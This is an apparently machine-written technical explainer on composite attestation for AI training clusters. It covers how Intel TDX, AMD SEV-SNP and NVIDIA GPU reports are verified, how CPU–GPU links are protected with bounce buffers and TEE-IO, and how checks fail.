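# Composite attestation of AI clusters: combining evidence from CPUs, GPUs and interconnects into one claim

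## What a cluster-wide claim must establish, and which parts can give evidence

Attestation lets a computer, or a single chip inside one, prove to someone elsewhere what it is and what it is running. The device measures its firmware and settings, usually by computing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the original changes). It then signs the measurements with a private key and sends the signed report to whoever requested it. Composite attestation covers a system of many devices by collecting a report from each, checking that the devices form one system, and giving a single result.

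AI clusters need composite attestation because a large training job runs on thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic for neural networks. The people with the most to lose often do not own the machines. A company that rents a cluster may want proof before it sends over the weights of an unreleased model, and an inspector may want to check an operator's declarations about a training run. Both want evidence for a claim such as "this job ran only on these 8,192 GPUs, with this software".

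No component can sign that statement. A GPU can sign for itself, and a CPU can sign for the software it started. The rest of the statement, especially the words "only" and "these", has to come from how someone combines thousands of smaller reports.

### One exchange between a device and a verifier

The smallest case is a single device. A verifier (a program or service that checks reports) generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the device. The device puts the nonce and its measurements into a report, signs it, and returns it with a chain of certificates. The device's own certificate contains the public key that matches the signing key, and each certificate is signed with the key of the one above it, up to a manufacturer's root certificate that the verifier already holds. The verifier checks the chain and the report's signature, then confirms that the nonce is the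 one it sent, which rules out a replay of an old report. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes or versions that each component's maker or owner has published as acceptable. If all the checks pass, the verifier signs an attestation result that another party can act on. In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, for example, a key broker service releases a model's decryption key only after attestation has succeeded.

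All of this depends on the private key staying secret. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture, and software, firmware and the host machine cannot access it.

The vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published in January 2023. The device is the attester, its signed report is evidence, and whoever acts on the verifier's result is the relying party. Separating the verifier from the relying party is useful because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA use different evidence formats, while results can share one format. A relying party can therefore trust one verifier and leave the chip makers' formats to it. However, a hacked verifier can sign anything, so Birkholz and colleagues allow a relying party to demand evidence from the verifier itself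 before relying on its results.

A correct nonce shows that the device signed after the verifier made the nonce, but the signed values may be much older. A machine can measure its firmware at boot, store the hashes, and sign them weeks later on request. Its state can also change a moment after it signs.

### Seven checks behind one sentence

The statement about the 8,192 GPUs requires seven checks, and if any of them fails, the statement is false or unsupported.

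1. Each device is genuine. The signature has to lead back to a key that the manufacturer put into real hardware, since anyone can write a program that returns plausible hashes. The word "these" also calls for a list of device identities. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that does not want every healthy laptop of a certain make on its network, only the laptops it owns.

2. Its state is approved. A genuine GPU may run firmware that its maker signed two years ago and has since found to be flawed, or someone may have switched its protections off. Secure boot, the start-up check that admits only signed firmware, catches neither problem, as Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, point out. Attestation can catch both, because the report includes firmware measurements and current security settings.

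3. The devices belong together. One impeccable CPU report and eight impeccable GPU reports do not place nine chips in the same server. An operator could collect the reports from a clean machine and run the job on another. Proof against this is what engineers mean by binding.

4. The links between them are protected. Two sound chips with a wiretap between them still leak, and someone who can alter traffic on the wire can change what the job computes.

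5. Every server runs the intended software. Measurement works in layers here: code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and the kernel can go on to measure an application. If the chain stops at the kernel, the evidence is silent about the training program.

6. No participant is missing from the list. A listed GPU that fails to report leaves a visible gap. A 1,025th server that nobody listed leaves none, and the only way to exclude it is for the listed servers to refuse to exchange data with any machine outside the list.

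7. The evidence is current. A nonce settles this for the moment of signing. The statement is in the past tense, though, and a training job can run for weeks.

The basic exchange deals fairly well with genuineness and approved state, which are facts about one chip. Valid signatures on individual chips cannot establish binding and completeness, however many there are, because these are facts about the whole set. Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026) acknowledge this limit in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, a draft standard from Microsoft and NVIDIA that would gather a server's evidence into one signed bundle. The signature on the bundle shows that nobody altered the included set, but not that the set was complete or that each device sat in the slot its label names. To check completeness, the verifier needs a trusted description of what the server should contain.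 To check physical location, it needs further hardware binding, which the draft leaves out.

### Why a GPU needs a confidential VM beside it

A virtual machine (VM) is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. A program called the hypervisor controls the VMs, and normally both it and whoever runs it can read everything in a VM's memory. In a confidential VM, the CPU prevents this by encrypting the memory with a key unique to that VM and blocking the host from accessing it, using a hardware feature that Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. The design assumes an attacker who already controls the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the boot firmware and the attached devices.

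A GPU relies on driver software on the CPU to load its program and data. If that driver runs in an ordinary VM, the operator can copy the data or swap the program before either reaches the GPU. For this reason, Gu and colleagues write, NVIDIA's GPU protection cannot work without a confidential VM. Intel likewise calls attesting the GPU alone an incomplete solution and recommends composite attestation of the CPU and GPU.

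*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how a confidential VM connects to a GPU. When the VM starts, its driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret session key. The VM then encrypts whatever it sends to the GPU and places it in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can see but cannot decrypt. The GPU fetches the data from the buffer and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. GPU programs may run only after attestation succeeds.

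This arrangement also determines which report supports which part of the claim. The GPU's report covers the chip's identity, firmware and security settings, but not the training program. A verifier has to get evidence for "with this software" from the confidential VM, so a cluster with 8,192 perfect GPU reports and no CPU reports would have no support for that part of the claim.

Protection of this kind is recent on GPUs. Academic designs such as Graviton and HIX came first, but Graviton required changes inside the GPU, and its designers could test it only in emulation. NVIDIA released the first commercial version in 2023 with its Hopper generation. It later added Protected PCIe, a mode that covers eight GPUs and four switches in one confidential VM. The Rubin generation is the third to support confidential computing. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports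 that on October 21, 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal and extended support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks. Confidential Bare Metal is an option for dedicated servers on which the model developer manages the software stack.

### The parts of a server, a rack and a cluster

A typical Hopper training server holds eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that let the GPUs exchange data over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. The CPUs reach the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. The server also has network cards, storage drives, often a data processing unit (DPU, a network card with its own onboard computer), and a baseboard management controller. This controller is a small separate computer with its own network port, through which technicians can cut the power, update firmware or use the machine as if they were at its keyboard, so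 an intruder who gained access to it could do great harm. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the controller from reaching a tenant's data and let it read little more than the card's health.

In newer systems, the rack replaces the server as the security domain. NVIDIA presents the whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as one domain. The rack joins 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs over NVLink, nine times as many GPUs as in a Hopper server.

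NVIDIA distinguishes two networks between the machines. The front-end network connects users and applications to the cluster, and the back-end network connects the GPUs to each other at very high speed. Cloud providers already manage the front-end network with DPUs, running their own control software on the DPU's processor cores. A tenant's traffic into and out of the cluster therefore passes through a computer that belongs to the operator.

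| Part | What it does | Evidence for a tenant's claim |
|---|---|---|
| CPU with a confidential VM | Runs the operating system, GPU driver and job code | Yes, one report per VM |
| GPU | Does the bulk of the computation | Yes, one report each |
| NVSwitch | Joins GPUs within a server | Yes, in Hopper's eight-GPU mode |
| Network card | Connects the server to others | Usually none |
| DPU | Runs network and storage functions, often for the operator | Usually none |
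| Management controller | Gives technicians remote access | Usually none |
| Scale-out switch (InfiniBand or Ethernet) | Joins servers or racks | Usually none |
| Storage | Holds training data and saved copies of the model | Usually none |

"Usually none" does not always mean that the hardware cannot sign. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists attestation support for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 DPU and the NVLink6 switch chip. It lists no InfiniBand or Ethernet switch chip. Who receives the evidence matters more. In an earlier version of the document, these devices report to the platform's root of trust, usually the management controller, so the operator holds the evidence.

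The composite formats now in draft follow the same pattern. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a joint result with entries for the CPU, the VM and the GPUs, but none for network cards, DPUs, management controllers or storage. The bundle that Sun and colleagues propose can include a network card, but it serves the platform operator, and they place attestation for tenants outside its scope. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) may change this. The draft covers devices that the host assigns directly to a confidential VM. A network adapter assigned this way would have to give the VM evidence of its identity, firmware and configuration, just as a GPU does.

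Leaving these parts out is defensible as long as nothing secret passes through them unencrypted. Gu and colleagues describe the general practice, in which the VM treats network devices and disks as hostile and encrypts data in its private memory before sending it to them. A compromised network card can then delay or discard the data but cannot read it. As a result, the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must behave correctly for the claim to hold, stays smaller. But this argument covers only the traffic that software actually encrypts. It also doesn't support the word "only" in the claim, because a verifier cannot learn what else the operator has plugged into a switch if the switch signs no evidence.

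### Counting the signers

An example cluster has 1,024 servers, each with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, for a total of 8,192 GPUs. Each server runs one confidential VM with exclusive use of all the server's GPUs and switches. According to NVIDIA's release notes, this is the only arrangement allowed for Protected PCIe on Hopper.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a sample check of one such server. The tool generates a nonce, fetches eight GPU reports and appraises them, then generates a second nonce for the four switch reports and appraises those. After both groups pass, it sets the GPUs to a ready state. Its closing table also lists a successful check of the topology, meaning how the GPUs and switches connect. The CPU's report on the confidential VM comes separately, making 13 reports per server. The whole cluster has 1,024 CPU reports, 8,192 GPU reports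 and 4,096 switch reports, from 13,312 signers in total.

At that size, rare faults become common. If each report had a 99.99% chance of being valid, independently of the others, all 13,312 would be valid in only about one attempt in four. A verifier that follows the sample and gives each CPU report its own nonce must also issue three nonces per server, 3,072 in all, and match each report to its nonce.

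Other kinds of equipment have one component that sends evidence for the whole machine. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large network router in which every slot produces its own evidence. A main slot, the lead attester, collects this evidence, adds evidence about the machine's layout and sends everything to the verifier. Most GPU servers lack such a component. Sun and colleagues write that to attest a whole server today, a verifier makes a separate request to each device, receives an independently signed answer from each, and has to work out for itself how the devices fit together.

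## Checking one confidential VM and one GPU

Each server in the example cluster has 13 signers, and the verifier has to check the CPU's evidence first. Software inside the confidential VM requests the GPU's report and passes it to the verifier, so the report is of little use until the verifier has checked what is running in the VM.

### What a TDX report contains

On an Intel server, Intel software called the TDX module manages the confidential VMs and keeps five measurements for each one. The launch measurement, MRTD, is a hash of the VM's initial memory, which is mainly virtual firmware, the code that starts the VM and loads the operating system. The module completes the hash before the VM first runs, and the value doesn't change after that.

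The other four measurements are in runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, and cover what the VM loads after launch. Software in the VM can only extend a register, not set it to a value of its choice. To extend it, the module appends the new measurement to the old value and stores the hash of the result.

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new measurement)

Extending a register again cannot restore an earlier value, so a malicious kernel cannot erase its own hash once the firmware has recorded it. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister et al., 2025), a study of confidential VMs in public clouds, gives the usual division of the registers. RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, and RTMR1 covers the operating system's code, such as the kernel. RTMR2 covers the boot settings, including the kernel's command line and the initial RAM disk, a small temporary file system that the kernel needs to start up. RTMR3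 is free for events after boot. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, users can extend it with measurements of their own software, which for a training job could include the training program.

One register can combine hundreds of events into a single value, so the VM also supplies an event log. The verifier repeats the extensions in log order and checks that the result matches the signed value. The log doesn't need its own signature, because a changed or missing entry would produce a different result.

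The report also has a 64-byte field, the report data, which software in the VM can fill with any data. This field holds the nonce, often together with a hash of a public key. *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* (Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, 2024) describes how the VM creates a fresh key pair, puts the hash of the public key in the report data and obtains a signed report. If the report passes, the verifier can conclude that the matching private key belongs to a VM in the reported state. The verifier can then open an encrypted channel to that VM and send it secrets, such as model weights.

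The verifier checks a TDX report in five steps:

1. Signature. The TDX module's report includes an authentication code that only the same machine can check, so a remote party cannot use the report as it stands. A small Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks the code and signs the report with an attestation key. The signed version is known as a quote. The verifier follows the signatures from the attestation key to a key that Intel has certified for that processor, and from there to Intel's root certificate. It also checks Intel's revocation lists.

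2. Platform security version. Intel raises a component's security version number when it fixes a flaw. These numbers fill 16 bytes of the report, and the first two bytes give the version of the TDX module, according to IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024). The verifier compares them with Intel's current list for that type of processor.

3. Debug flag. Permission to debug a VM is fixed when the host creates it, and Intel includes the setting in the report. In debug mode the hypervisor can access the VM's CPU state and private memory, as Microsoft's *Azure Attestation EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* notes, so the flag has to be off.

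4. Measurements. The verifier compares MRTD with its reference value before it looks at the registers, because the virtual firmware makes the first entries in them. Malicious firmware could record the hash of an approved kernel and then start a different one.

5. Report data. The field has to match the nonce and the public key that the verifier expects.

The measurements are only as useful as the reference values they are compared with. Intel (2026) suggests building a known-good VM, collecting its evidence and using those values as the reference. This can show that a new VM matches the original, but any flaw or back door in the original will also pass. A stronger method is to build the firmware independently from public source code and compute the expected hash. That works only if the provider publishes the code and the build gives the same result every time.

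### What differs on an AMD server

On an AMD server, the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the CPU chip, produces and signs the SEV-SNP report. The VM requests the report through an encrypted channel. The hypervisor carries the messages but cannot read them or alter them undetected. It can still delay them, and Google Cloud warns that a host can throttle a VM's access to the Secure Processor. The whole report is 1,184 bytes, according to Debian's source file *abi.go*.

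| What the verifier needs | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD | One 48-byte measurement |
| Measurements after launch | Four runtime registers | No registers in the report |
| Space for a nonce or key hash | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Debug permission | Flag in the VM's attributes | Part of the VM's policy field |
| Platform version | 16 bytes of security version numbers | Versions of firmware and microcode |
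| Signer | Quoting enclave | AMD Secure Processor |

SEV-SNP's lack of runtime registers makes the largest difference. Eisoldt and colleagues point out that its launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, not the kernel or anything loaded after it. Measured direct boot can close part of this gap. The host puts hashes of the kernel, initial RAM disk and command line into a table inside the firmware image, so the launch measurement covers them too. When the VM starts, the firmware hashes the actual files and compares the results with the table. If the host puts false hashes in the table, the launch measurement won't match the expected value, and if it swaps the files, the firmware's comparison fails.

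Another option is a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records boot measurements in many PCs. SEV-SNP can divide a VM into four privilege levels, and the virtual TPM can run at the highest one, out of reach of the operating system. The report contains the privilege level of the requester. According to AMD, software can request a report only for its own level or a less privileged one. The host can also request a report about a VM, in which case the level field contains a special value. A verifier that ignores this field could mistake a report requested by the host for one requested inside the VM.

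The signing key affects whether the verifier can identify the machine. The Secure Processor can sign with the VCEK, a key derived from secrets unique to the chip, or with the VLEK, which is derived from a seed that AMD maintains for each cloud provider. A VLEK signature shows that the report comes from a genuine AMD processor at that provider, but the certificate does not identify the chip. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Amazon Web Services (AWS) used the VLEK. A claim about 1,024 particular servers needs chip-specific keys or some other proof of identity.

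The hypervisor sets the platform version in an AMD report, even though the design treats the hypervisor as hostile. The firmware rejects any value above the installed version, so an operator can make a server look older than it is, but not newer.

### How far up the software the evidence reaches

Scopelliti and colleagues sort the evidence about a confidential VM into attestation levels, each including the ones below it. The lowest level, AL0, has no attestation.

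- AL1 covers the CPU hardware and its protection features. The signature is genuine, the platform is up to date and the report is fresh.
- AL2 adds the VM's firmware, which the verifier checks through the launch measurement.
- AL3 adds the kernel, initial RAM disk and kernel command line.
- AL4 adds the main file system, with the operating system's other programs and the applications.

Papers define these levels slightly differently. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) puts the server's own firmware and microcode updates in AL2, whereas Scopelliti and colleagues include the microcode version in AL1. A provider that advertises "AL2" should therefore list the components it means.

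Stopping at AL2 can give no more protection than not checking at all. In an attack that Scopelliti and colleagues describe, the VM starts with approved firmware but then loads an attacker's operating system. The attacker creates a key pair outside the VM and has the VM put the hash of the public key in the report data. The CPU's signature is valid and the firmware matches, so the verifier opens an encrypted channel to the attacker's computer, which need not be a confidential VM. On TDX, a verifier that checked MRTD but skipped the runtime registers would make the same mistake.

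The phrase "with this software" in the cluster claim requires AL4. Systems commonly reach it with dm-verity, a Linux feature that builds a tree of hashes over a read-only file system. Changing any block changes the root hash at the top of the tree. If the root hash is on the kernel command line, the verifier has already checked it at AL3, and on TDX it is measured into RTMR2. The kernel then checks each block against the tree when reading it. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture instead records programs as they load, but it misses some components, and an attacker may be able to change a file between its measurement and its use. dm-verity is the better fit for a training image that stays the same throughout the job.

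A cloud tenant may be unable to complete these checks without trusting the provider. Scopelliti and colleagues tested SEV-SNP VMs on the three largest clouds, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, on March 26, 2024. All three reached AL4 if the tenant trusted the provider. Without that trust, AWS reached AL2, Google Cloud AL1 and Azure AL0.

The reasons differed by provider. AWS had published its firmware's source code, and the researchers could reproduce the launch measurement. But AWS measured the kernel with a virtual TPM inside the hypervisor, which tenants of a confidential VM should not have to trust. Google's firmware was closed, so tenants could not inspect the code behind the launch measurement. Azure gave tenants only a report that it had stored at boot. That report did not contain the verifier's nonce, so nobody outside Microsoft could rule out a replay.

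A year later, Eisoldt and colleagues examined five services, including Google's TDX VMs, and found none that let a tenant verify every component. The runtime registers were of limited help to Google's tenants because closed Google firmware made the entries. On AWS, a closed tool modified the tenant's disk image before launch. The tenant could not export the modified image and so could not compute a reference value for it. According to a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source developer conference, clouds still differ in whether their evidence covers the virtual TPM, and the state of secure boot remains unknown.

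These ratings will go out of date as the providers change their services. They apply only to VMs on shared servers, because Scopelliti and colleagues left out dedicated machines on account of their cost. A customer who rents 1,024 whole servers is closer to the dedicated case and may be able to insist on firmware with public source code. It would be wise to settle this before signing the contract, since no verifier can make up for evidence the provider withholds.

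### The GPU's certificates, measurements and manifests

The GPU check resembles the CPU check, but NVIDIA supplies almost everything in it, including the device's identity, the firmware and the reference values. Gu and colleagues describe the procedure for a single Hopper GPU:

1. The verifier, running in the confidential VM, collects five certificates. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU. The provisioner, model and root certificates come from the NVIDIA driver. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root, the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy.

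2. It checks the signatures up to the root. It also asks NVIDIA's online revocation service whether each certificate is still valid, which takes several requests per GPU.

3. It retrieves the attestation report and checks the signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component or setting, and a separate block that identifies the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's boot firmware).

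4. It uses those identifiers to download two reference integrity manifests from NVIDIA, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version. A manifest is a signed file of approved measurements. The verifier checks the format, certificates and signature of both files, again using its own copy of the root certificate.

5. It compares the measurements in the report with the values that the manifests allow. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state.

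6. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to the ready state, in which it accepts work.

The GPU uses an identity key to prove which chip it is and an attestation key to sign reports. The identity key is fused into the chip and never changes. At startup, the GPU authenticates its first firmware, measures certain security fuses and derives the attestation key from those measurements. The identity key then signs the attestation key's certificate, which links the two keys.

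In Intel's (2026) sample result for a Blackwell GPU, the certificates on the two manifests expire in late 2027, while the GPU's own certificate chain expires in the year 9999. A compromised GPU's certificate will therefore not expire in practice, so NVIDIA has to revoke it and the verifier has to detect the revocation.

A match means that NVIDIA approved the firmware. It does not let anyone else judge whether the firmware is safe, because NVIDIA distributes it only in compiled form and outsiders cannot rebuild it from source. In 2024, the tenant of an AWS VM could do more to check the VM's virtual firmware than the owner of a Hopper GPU can do to check the GPU's firmware.

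In the final step, the user's software in the VM switches the GPU to the ready state. Malicious software could do this after a failed check or without any check. The driver must be trustworthy too, because it sets up the encrypted session with the GPU. Google Cloud therefore recommends secure boot, which makes the VM load only GPU drivers that the Linux distributor has signed. The GPU check is trustworthy only if the VM's evidence covers both the driver and the verifier program.

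Some of this account is inference, because Gu and colleagues could study the driver's open-source kernel module but not the code inside the GPU. For that code, they relied on patents, talks and forum posts, which sometimes conflict. According to NVIDIA's patents, reports are signed by SEC2, a security processor on the GPU, but an NVIDIA presentation lists this as the job of another one, the Foundation Security Processor. The sources also conflict about which of the two switches on confidential mode. How SEC2 receives and starts its own firmware is unknown, and Gu and colleagues call their description of it speculation.

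This makes no difference to the verifier's procedure, because both processors are inside the GPU and belong to the trusted computing base, and the signature looks the same either way. It matters more for judging how hard the signing key is to steal, which depends on which firmware can reach the key. Public documents do not settle which firmware can.

### Choosing who runs the check

The relying party can have the GPU evidence checked in the VM, by NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), or through Intel Trust Authority, a hosted service that also checks the CPU evidence.

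| Where the GPU check runs | What must be online | Whom the relying party trusts |
|---|---|---|
| In the confidential VM | NVIDIA's manifest and revocation services | NVIDIA as maker, and the verifier program in the VM |
| NRAS | NRAS | NVIDIA as maker and as verifier |
| Intel Trust Authority, standard setup | Intel's service and NRAS | Intel and NVIDIA, both as makers and as verifiers |

Checking the GPU from inside the VM adds no outside verifier, but a remote party has no reason to believe the result until it has verified the VM, because a malicious VM could falsely report success. The CPU check must therefore run outside the VM, for example on the customer's own computer. The customer can also move the GPU check there. The `nvattest` tool can collect evidence with a nonce, save it to a file and verify it in a separate step.

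NRAS saves the customer the work of maintaining a GPU verifier. Anyone who accepts the GPU already relies on NVIDIA's keys and manifests, so the new risk is that someone could break into the service and sign false approvals.

Intel Trust Authority verifies the TDX quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, the number in one server of the example cluster. If NRAS is down or too slow, Intel's service returns no result, even if the CPU evidence is valid. Customers who do not supply an NRAS access key get no guaranteed service level and may run into request limits. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which removes the call to NRAS during the check but still depends on NVIDIA's services for manifests and certificate status.

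The CPU check is easier to do offline. Intel's verification library accepts version lists and revocation lists that the customer downloaded in advance. For AMD, Google Cloud keeps the chip certificates on the VM, so the verifier does not have to fetch them from AMD each time. Offline data goes out of date, so a verifier with last year's revocation list will accept a key that Intel revoked last month.

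A customer about to send valuable weights to someone else's cluster is probably best off verifying both devices on its own computer. That leaves the fewest parties to trust, though the customer has to keep the software and policies up to date. A hosted service makes more sense when several relying parties need the same answer and would not accept one from the customer. Scopelliti and colleagues point out that a third-party service shifts trust to another company and cannot produce evidence that the cloud provider has not released.

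### What a failed check looks like

Some problems don't invalidate any signature. A VM in debug mode can produce a genuine quote with the right MRTD, and only the debug flag shows that it is in debug mode. The operator could read whatever the customer sends to such a VM. Intel warns users of SGX, its older technology for isolating single programs, never to trust a debug enclave with any secret, and the same reasoning applies to a TDX VM in debug mode. GPU results have an equivalent debug entry, which reads "disabled" for both GPUs in Intel's sample.

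Outdated firmware is less clear-cut. Intel's library can return eleven results for a TDX quote. One is a clean pass, and three are final failures: an invalid signature, a revoked key and an unspecified error. The customer decides whether to accept the other seven, which include missing patches, risky hardware settings and flaws that the VM's own software has to work around.

One of those outcomes is a recommendation to relaunch the VM. It means the operator updated the TDX software while the VM was running. The platform is now up to date, but an attacker may have exploited a flaw in the old version before the update. The customer has to decide whether the secrets already in the VM are still safe.

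Stale data can produce a false pass. Intel's library compares the dates on its version and revocation lists with a date that the caller provides. If a list has expired, the library sets a separate status value instead of returning an error, so a program that doesn't check that value might miss the problem. Under Intel's strict policy, a quote passes only if the library reports success, no list has expired and the outcome is a clean pass. The caller also needs a trustworthy clock, because a false date could make an expired list look current.

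If NVIDIA revokes a device certificate, one GPU fails attestation, but if it revokes the certificate on a manifest, every GPU that needs that manifest fails, even though the chips haven't changed. Intel tells callers not to fall back on a more lenient policy after a final failure such as a revoked key.

If a reference value is missing, the verifier cannot determine whether the component is good or bad. NVIDIA's manifest service may have no file for a certain VBIOS, or the customer's copy of Intel's list may be too old to include a new TDX module. In the second case the server may be fine, and the verifier's data needs updating. Until then the verifier should reject the device, because an attacker's firmware would have no reference value either.

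A nonce mismatch may mean that someone has replayed an old report, or it may have an innocent cause, such as a program mixing up the answers to two requests. If NRAS responds slowly, the nonce can also expire before Intel Trust Authority finishes, and the client has to start again. A fresh request usually resolves the problem.

An AMD report can also be unsigned, because the firmware fills the signature field with zeros if the platform's configuration hides the chip's key. The rest of the report may look normal, but nothing in it counts as evidence.

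A failed measurement does not always mean an attack. Google Cloud lists a known issue in which GPU attestation fails with a mismatch at measurement record 9, and says that it is working with NVIDIA on a fix. The user has to stop the VM completely and start it again, because restarting the operating system from inside the VM does not help. A verifier cannot distinguish this fault from altered GPU firmware, so the only safe response is to keep the GPU out of the job until a new report passes.

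## Protecting the CPU–GPU link and proving that both ends belong to one server

After the VM and the GPU have both passed their checks, data still has to travel between them over PCIe, and the operator controls everything along the way. Host software can reroute the traffic, and a technician can fit a bus analyzer, a common debugging tool, between the motherboard and the card to record it. The relying party needs to know that nobody can read or change the traffic, and that the GPU receiving it is the one that signed the report.

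Two methods protect traffic between the CPU and GPU. With bounce buffers, software in the VM encrypts the data and places it in shared memory, where the GPU reads it. With TEE-IO, the CPU lets the GPU access the VM's private memory, and the PCIe hardware encrypts the link. Proving that the CPU and GPU attestation reports come from connected devices requires more than encryption, and current methods differ widely in what they prove.

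### Bounce buffers and session keys

The host can read the bounce buffer, so the protection depends on the session key. The VM and the GPU agree on that key through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol for authenticating devices, reporting their measurements and agreeing on keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the method as a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Both can then compute the same key, but the host, which carries the messages, cannot. Diffie–Hellman alone would not stop the host from impersonating the GPU, so in SPDM the device signs its part of the exchange with a key from its certificate chain.

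According to Gu and colleagues, the driver for a Hopper GPU agrees on a master key with the GPU System Processor, a small processor that handles setup and resource management. The two then derive separate keys from the master key for commands and for memory transfers.

A transfer to the GPU then takes four steps:

1. The driver encrypts the data in private memory with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also produces a tag, a short code for detecting changes.
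2. It places the encrypted data and the tag in the bounce buffer.
3. The GPU copies both from the buffer.
4. The GPU recomputes the tag. If the two tags match, it puts the decrypted data in its protected region, which can take up about 90% of its memory.

The cipher needs a third input besides the key and the data:

(encrypted data, tag) = AES-GCM(key, IV, data)

The initialization vector (IV) is a 96-bit number that must differ for every message, because reusing one with the same key weakens the encryption. NVIDIA's software increases it by one each time. The receiver keeps its own count and ignores any value the sender supplies. If an attacker resends an old message, the receiver decrypts it with the wrong IV, so the authentication tag does not match. The host can still see how much data moves and when, and it can cut the connection.

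NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that an application will crash if it runs out of IVs in Protected PCIe, the mode that the example cluster uses. A 96-bit IV has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values, more than any job could use, so part of it is presumably fixed to identify the channel. In other modes on Hopper, the software can replace the key and start counting again. Protected PCIe does not support this, so the only way to get new keys is to shut down the VM and relaunch it. NVIDIA also advises users to check the research on how much data one AES key can safely protect. For a training job that runs for weeks, the operator may have to plan restarts around this limit.

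### Direct access with TEE-IO

TEE-IO eliminates the shared memory and the copying. The name combines "trusted execution environment", the general term for protected areas such as confidential VMs, with "input/output". TEE-IO relies on two parts of the PCIe standard. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) sets the rules for admitting a device to a confidential VM. Intel implements TEE-IO as TDX Connect, and AMD implements it as SEV-TIO.

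The untrusted host cannot run this process, so the job falls to a security manager on the CPU side, which is the TDX module on Intel servers and the Secure Processor on AMD servers. The device has a security manager of its own. According to the Linux kernel developers' description of TDISP, the host sets up the link and assigns the device, while the VM validates the device and puts it into operation. With a GPU, the steps are as follows:

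1. The CPU's security manager authenticates the GPU over SPDM and installs encryption keys at both ends of the PCIe link.
2. The host assigns the GPU to the VM. At the VM's request, the security manager locks the GPU's interface, which freezes the settings that decide who can control the GPU and what memory it can reach.
3. The VM obtains the GPU's identity, its measurements and a description of the locked interface, and compares them with its policy.
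4. If the VM accepts the GPU, the interface enters the run state. The GPU can then read and write the VM's private memory directly.

An ordinary Linux driver on the host could install the link keys, but the kernel developers give that task to the security manager so that the VM can later query it about the device without trusting the host.

Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, proposes Linux changes for AMD servers that let a user in the VM lock the device with one command, accept it with a second and then load its driver. Three of the nine changes stop Linux from treating an accepted device as untrusted, so that, for example, its data is no longer forced through bounce buffers.

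Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU and the GPU must both support TDISP and IDE, and that any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through.

Encryption in hardware can also have flaws. In December 2025, Intel (2025) disclosed three flaws in IDE that affect its Xeon 6 processors with performance cores (P-cores). The flaws involve packets that arrive in a forbidden order, requests that time out and writes that arrive late. An attacker could use them to read or redirect some data. Intel employees found the flaws, and the company rates them as low severity, partly because an attack is complex and requires privileged access to the host. An operator already has that access, so this requirement does not protect a tenant from the operator.

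### What runs in production in late 2026

All 1,024 Hopper servers in the example cluster need bounce buffers because they cannot use TEE-IO, which NVIDIA offers only from the Blackwell generation on. On newer servers, software support for TEE-IO lags behind the hardware.

| Part | Support for TEE-IO | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU | Xeon 6 with P-cores | Hardware on sale; production release expected with TDX module 2.1 |
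| AMD CPU | Models with SEV-TIO | Specification public; Linux patches for VMs proposed in February 2026 |
| NVIDIA GPU | Blackwell, not Hopper | August 2025 release offered bounce buffers only |
| Linux | AMD link encryption since version 6.19 | Full device assignment not confirmed in any release |

Intel first announced that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect and that support from operating systems and devices would probably follow later in 2025. The December 2025 advisory still described the first production release as expected, with version 2.1 of the TDX module. Intel's *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface 2.0 extension* (2026), which specifies how a VM and its host communicate about such devices, was a draft in February 2026 and did not commit Intel to any product. In September, Intel also published a draft programming interface for a simplified version of TDX Connect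 and listed it among the documents still open to change.

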